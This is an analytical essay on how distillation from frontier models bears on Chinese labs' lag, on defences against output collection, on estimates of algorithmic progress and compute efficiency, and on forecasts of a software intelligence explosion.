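If effective compute grows tenfold a year (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), an independent lab that trails by a factor of 2.5 is 4.8 months behind, and stays there as long as that factor and the growth rate don't change. A lab that trails by a factor of 10 would be a full year behind. But if distillation makes that lab's compute four times as effective, the factor falls to 2.5 and its lag is also 4.8 months. The lag alone therefore doesn't show whether a lab relies on distillation.

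Ho thinks the lag has been steady because the compute gap between Chinese and American labs has not changed much. His explanation is consistent with any constant amount of help from distillation, including none.

In Raschka's list, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind, and it came out in July 2024, before the campaigns that US agencies date from late 2024. This suggests that a short lag doesn't require large-scale copying of reasoning traces, although Meta had far more compute than the Chinese labs. Amazon is also a rich American company, but its Ergo model came out 175 days behind, further than any of the three Chinese models.

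Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after that model's release. Ho suggests that a new training run typically takes three months, so Moonshot had probably built most of K3.1 Pro's ability before Fable 5.1 came out. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models, or added a short round of fine-tuning on Fable 5.1's outputs at the end. MiniMax, by contrast, switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that its work closely followed Anthropic's release schedule.

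### Models trained without another model's traces

A strong reasoning model built without help from another would show that distillation is optional. In one sense OpenAI's o1 was the first example, because there was no earlier reasoning model to copy. But OpenAI was the lab at the frontier, and a follower with less compute might still be unable to build one without distillation.

Beren's main example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which came close to o1's score on the 2024 AIME through RLVR alone. This is strong evidence that a follower can develop this ability from its own attempts, although it is slightly weakened because the base model's pre-training data included answers from OpenAI's models.

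Beren also mentions a recent Microsoft model whose developers set out to have it learn to reason from scratch. He is moderately sceptical that they removed every reasoning trace from the training text, because such traces are now "plastered all over the internet". The same doubt applies to any model pre-trained on recent web pages. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B largely avoids this problem because that model came out before o1, but the model reached only 22.3% on the AIME. The cleanest test therefore involves a small and fairly weak model, and indirect copying remains possible for all the more impressive ones.

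This possibility matters less for Beren's argument than for a claim of complete independence. If the traces a lab needs to get started are already on the public web or come from open-weight models, an American company can't block access to them by closing accounts. Lambert points out that strong open-weight teachers remove the need for access to Claude or GPT. American developers also use open-weight teachers, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

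### What happens when access is cut

The most direct way to test whether a lab depends on distilling a rival's models is to cut off its access and see whether it falls further behind. Formal bans have not cut off access. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, yet it still reported the 16 million exchanges.

Technical defences may come closer to preventing distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported in November that its simulated attempts to obtain protected reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards.

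Cutting a student model's training data by 90% would not necessarily cut what it learns by 90%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an AI industry body, says that the result depends partly on how many outputs a developer obtains and how much compute it has for training. Additional data also brings diminishing returns. In the experiments with R1's traces and similar data, the first thousand examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score about as much as the next 799,000. A 90% cut to MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would leave 1.3 million, more than the whole set used for R1's students, and a 99% cut would leave 130,000.

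The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Allouah and colleagues tested defences of this kind. The strongest defence cut the student's GSM8K score from about 57% to 34%, but also lowered the teacher's accuracy by five points. A student trained with more weight on the most useful traces still reached 52%.

It is too early to see any effect of the new defences on rival models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the shortest lag in Raschka's list, on 4 November, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before the announcement. The first models trained largely under the new defences should appear in 2027. A longer lag for those models would fit the view that Chinese labs depend on American outputs, but would not prove it, because Ho expects that the American lead in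 data centres could widen the compute gap over the same period. If the lag stays at three to five months even so, it will be hard to argue that distillation from American models is the core of these companies' progress.

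## Whether distillation counts in estimates of algorithmic progress

Developers that match a leader's earlier models within months, often with less computing power, are getting more out of each unit of compute. Algorithmic progress is the usual name for this, and it means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If one model needed F₁ operations to reach some score, and a model released m months later needed only F₂, then

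yearly rate = (F₁ / F₂)^(12/m)

If a model matches an earlier model's score six months later with a third of the compute, the implied rate of algorithmic progress is 9× a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms, so the term "algorithmic" is imprecise.

It is less clear what to include in F₂ when the later model is a student. The student needs its own pre-training, the teacher's traces and a round of fine-tuning, and the teacher had to be trained first. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that researchers typically count only the small model's training compute, which makes distillation look like a large gain in efficiency.

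### The compute behind R1's students

The standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to predict each token. Training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, but generating text needs only the first two. A model such as R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so only those are counted.

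DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Alibaba reported pre-training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as much as R1. Distillation took less than a thousandth as many operations as the student's pre-training. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Generating them took roughly 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and two or three passes of fine-tuning took another 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹.

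The teacher also generated traces that DeepSeek threw away, so the real figure is higher. But DeepSeek reported using 5,000 GPU hours to create the data, and chips of that kind can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Even at that speed, creating the data would have taken 1.8 × 10²² operations, or half a percent of the pre-training compute.

The 32-billion-parameter student took about 86% as much training compute as R1, so its main advantage is the memory it saves. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student took about 50% more training compute than R1. Meta pre-trained models of that generation on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model of this size.

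Only the smaller student models took much less compute to train than R1. Pre-training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²³ operations, 1/25 of R1's total, and Alibaba's extra training in mathematics adds somewhat to that.

### How much of the teacher to charge

The next table adds R1's training compute to that of each Qwen student, first in full and then split equally among DeepSeek's six students. The figures are in units of 10²⁴ operations, and R1's total is 4.0.

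| Student | Own training only | Plus all of R1's | Plus a sixth of R1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.16 | 4.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.76 | 4.76 | 1.42 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.51 | 5.51 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.46 | 7.46 | 4.12 |

If all of the teacher's training compute is counted toward a student, distillation can never save training compute, because the total is the teacher's compute plus the student's own. If R1's compute is instead divided equally among its six students, the smallest student's total falls to about a fifth of R1's, while the largest Qwen student's total is still slightly above R1's.

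Dividing R1's training compute among six students is arbitrary, though, because many other groups trained students on R1's traces and DeepSeek also offered R1 itself to users. If the compute is divided among a thousand students, each one's share is 0.004, which hardly changes the first column. If DeepSeek would have trained R1 anyway, there's a case for assigning none of its compute to the students.

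If the teacher's training compute is left out because the teacher already existed, the base model's should be left out too, since DeepSeek didn't pre-train Qwen2.5 and could download it. The 32-billion-parameter student would then have required only the 2 or 3 × 10²¹ operations of distillation, less than a thousandth of R1's training compute. The usual practice is to count all of the base model's training compute and none of the teacher's. I don't think this convention has a deeper justification than that the base model's parameters end up inside the student.

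Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. An estimate of the compute needed to give one more model R1's skill can leave it out, but an estimate of the compute needed to develop that skill in the first place has to include it.

An estimate can show fast progress or none, depending on whether it counts the teacher's compute. VibeThinker-1.5B matched R1's score on the 2024 AIME ten months after R1's release, starting from the same base model as DeepSeek's smallest student. If only the base model's compute counts, the compute needed for that score fell 25-fold in ten months, a yearly rate of 25^(12/10), or about 48×. If the estimate adds a teacher that took as much compute as R1, the total is 4.16 against R1's 4.0, so the compute needed hasn't fallen at all. Alibaba released the base model four months before R1 came out, so none of the 48× can reflect better pre-training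 after R1. The rate holds only for mathematics.

### Efficiency gains on different tests

Instead of using R1 as the comparison, one can estimate how much pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same score. In an August 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of one model family. It used the curve to convert a reasoning model's score into an equivalent amount of pre-training compute, then divided that by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from. This gave a gain of about 9× for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and a central estimate of around 10× across models and tests.

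As Epoch AI found, the savings for R1's Qwen students were far larger on MATH than on GPQA Diamond. Their mostly mathematical training data is one reason, and the shape of such curves may be another. If s is the score and a and b are fitted constants, a simple S-shaped curve gives

log₁₀(compute) = (ln[s / (1 − s)] − a) / b

If b is 1.5, going from 50% to 57% takes about 1.5 times the compute, while going from 90% to 97% takes about seven times. The Qwen students scored 84% to 94% on MATH-500 and 34% to 62% on GPQA Diamond, so a gain of the same number of points would look like a much larger compute saving on MATH-500.

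Broader comparisons suggest a smaller effect. Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens is also a sixfold saving in training compute when the models compared are the same size. Ho treats this as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The bound applies to only one model, excludes the teacher's compute, and doesn't rule out larger savings on a single subject.

Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the model's efficiency gain to that longer thinking. The models distilled from R1 also write long reasoning traces, so comparing training compute alone makes them look more efficient than they are.

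### The published rates

Ho is the first author of two of the best-known estimates, a 2024 paper on pre-training with Besiroglu and colleagues and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) with Denain and colleagues. Scher (2025) measured catch-up progress directly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) study the cost of running models rather than training them. The table also includes Ho's personal best guess from February 2026.

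| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute | about 3× | largely outside its scope |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute | 6× | left out of the main estimate |
| Scher | Training compute | 16× (median) | included, teacher not charged |
| Ho's guess | All training compute | 10× | included as better data |
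| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute to run a model | about 3× | included |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a given score | 13× | included |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well a model predicts text. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they found the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of 2.7 a year. The data end before the models distilled from R1 existed. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces would probably not have affected the result much, because it improves a model's answers to problems more than its predictions of ordinary text.

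*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into one capability score, C, and relates it to training compute, F:

C = k · log F + b

The researchers estimate k from families of models trained by the same recipe, and they measure algorithmic progress as the rise in b over time. A distilled model distorts this measure because its F omits the teacher's compute. Suppose tenfold more compute adds 10 points to C. Setting F to 0.16 instead of 4.16 for DeepSeek's smallest student then makes its b look 14 points higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main dataset for a related reason: they wanted to capture how compute relates to capability in frontier models.

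They still found 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families. This is the best evidence that distillation doesn't account for all the measured progress. It isn't conclusive, because some distillation is undisclosed or accidental.

Scher used a more direct method. For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line through them over time. The median slope was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. These lines are often fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI points out that one of them fell by 30,000× a year. Because the method selects the models that needed the least training compute at each level, a few successful distilled models can have a large effect on the estimate.

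Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of running each benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token. Among models that improved on either price or score, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3× a year. For open-weight models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins, it fell 4.6×. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2× a year from algorithmic progress, which they explicitly define to include distillation. But the result depends on which models are included. With every open-weight model, the same calculation gives 0.85×, meaning no progress.

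Roodman and Bye made no such adjustments, so their 13× also includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average price decline across five benchmarks at 47% a quarter. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by 75× a year, and the decline slows to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. Distillation would produce the same pattern, since distilled models can reach a score soon after the first model does, but prices alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

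Ho's estimate of 10× a year is a judgment, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He points out that this rate looks strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

### Better data or better algorithms

Beren Millidge of Zyphra argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from data. In Epoch AI's summary, he says developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. He cites Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, as one example.

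On this view, distillation produces real gains, but they shouldn't be called algorithmic progress. The distinction matters for predicting future progress because anyone can reuse a published algorithm indefinitely, while a developer who has already distilled what one teacher model can offer needs a better teacher, or human experts, to keep improving the data. Ho agrees that data probably accounts for most of the progress, but isn't convinced by the quantitative argument, partly because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also find rapid progress.

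*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve distillation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older designs and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of it came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. All the other innovations they studied together contributed only 2.6×.

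The benefit of the Transformer grows with scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20×. A study that compares models over time will therefore show steady algorithmic progress even if developers are only training larger Transformers. The experiments were very small, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. But if the results are roughly right, little distillation is needed to explain the rate of 3× a year before 2023.

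### Cheaper to run or cheaper to train

Steven Byrnes builds on those experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He notes that three well-known figures are close: the 8-month halving time, the 3× in *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence, because the halving time mostly reflects the growing advantage of the Transformer and Amodei's figure may count some hardware improvements twice. Excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction, he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

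He accepts the 3× figure for running models and proposes that distillation is its main cause. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small ones, which then reach scores that used to require a larger model. The price of a given score falls even if training a model from scratch has not become more efficient.

R1's students fit this account fairly well. The 32-billion-parameter student saved almost no training compute, while the small ones need far less computation per token than R1. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. The possible reasons they suggest include greater use of distillation and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token, but their data can't separate the two.

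Long pre-training is another competing explanation for the fall in prices. Qwen2.5's smallest models were trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 12,000 per parameter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This takes more training compute than a larger model would need for the same performance, but makes the finished model cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut running costs about tenfold. Some of the fall in prices therefore comes from spending more on training, whether or not the model learned from a teacher.

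Byrnes expects better data to improve training efficiency but can't say by how much, and he doesn't claim that distillation has no effect. His one rough calculation concerns nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests the 600-fold saving might break down as 6× from hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from data. The data are mostly carefully selected educational web pages, so the 8× is weak evidence of how much distillation helps.

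### Whether the saving is real

The best argument for counting distillation is that it reduces the compute needed to train a model with a given ability. A developer who wants a model with R1's skill in mathematics can now train one with a small fraction of R1's training compute, and R1's traces will remain available. Nobody counts the compute used in failed experiments against the network design they led to, so counting the teacher's compute against the student applies a stricter rule to distillation than to other research. This argument is strongest for questions about who can obtain an ability. If a frontier model can help someone build a weapon, it matters how soon a group with little compute can train a model that does the same, regardless of whether the saving came from an algorithm or a teacher.

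The best argument against counting distillation is that its savings stop at the frontier, so they don't add to effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency) in the usual way. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ operations. A new algorithm with a gain of 4× lets a developer train a model with that budget as if it had 4 × 10²⁵, which should make it better than any existing model. Distillation with a measured gain of 4× lets a developer match the existing model with a quarter of the compute. But a student trained with the full 10²⁵ would not necessarily perform like a model trained with four times as much, because no teacher exists at that level. Epoch AI notes that the definition of effective compute doesn't work for distilled models for this reason.

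Student models sometimes outperform their teachers with the help of filtering and reinforcement learning. But those gains have been modest compared with the compute that distillation saves in reaching capabilities below the frontier.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different quantities. A measure of catch-up progress should include distilled models, because leaving them out would understate how quickly abilities spread. A measure of frontier progress should exclude any part of the gain that depends on a stronger model already existing.

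### Forecasting the frontier from a catch-up rate

Confusing the two rates leads to large errors because the rates compound. If a lab already has the best model and its compute stays fixed for three years, Scher's median of 16× a year implies that its effective compute will grow 4,096-fold. But if only 3× of that applies at the frontier and the rest comes from following existing models, the growth is 27-fold, and the forecast is about 150 times too high.

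Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a gap of this kind in real data. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000×. Over the same period, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency by only 7.5×, and frontier advances came mainly from a nearly 5,000× increase in training compute. Developers' own methods also mattered, with differences of up to 61× in the compute needed for the same capability. Even so, applying the 8,000× figure to the frontier would have greatly overstated algorithmic progress there.

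Prices have diverged in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The falling cost of matching last year's performance is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next advance.

The choice of rate matters most in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more compute. Tadepalli's model of this separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, which is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Neither can make up for the other, so running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task it can't do.

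For efficiency, the condition is

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort > 1

Tadepalli uses 0.92 for efficiency, which is the natural logarithm of a 2.5-fold yearly gain, and 0.86 for research effort, based on staff growth at the leading labs. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. Using Roodman and Bye's 13× instead would give about 3.0. The lowest of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines, a gain of only 2.6× over eleven years, would give 0.1. In simulations that vary all the inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time, and the efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

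Distillation belongs in this calculation because a lab can distil its best model into a cheaper one and run more copies of it as researchers, which is what efficiency means here. Half the weight in Tadepalli's rate comes from *The Price of Progress*, which counts distillation. But in the model, efficiency and capability each improve at their own constant rate. If Byrnes is right that better teachers drive most of the efficiency gains, those gains would slow soon after capability gains did.

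Ho describes a similar problem with earlier forecasts, many of which assumed that training efficiency improves 3× a year. Replacing that with his estimate of 10× makes an explosion look much more likely. But if much of the difference comes from distillation, the higher rate doesn't apply to a lab trying to build a model better than any that exists. Ho's own correction concerns the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales, which would also disappear if training compute stopped growing. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible.
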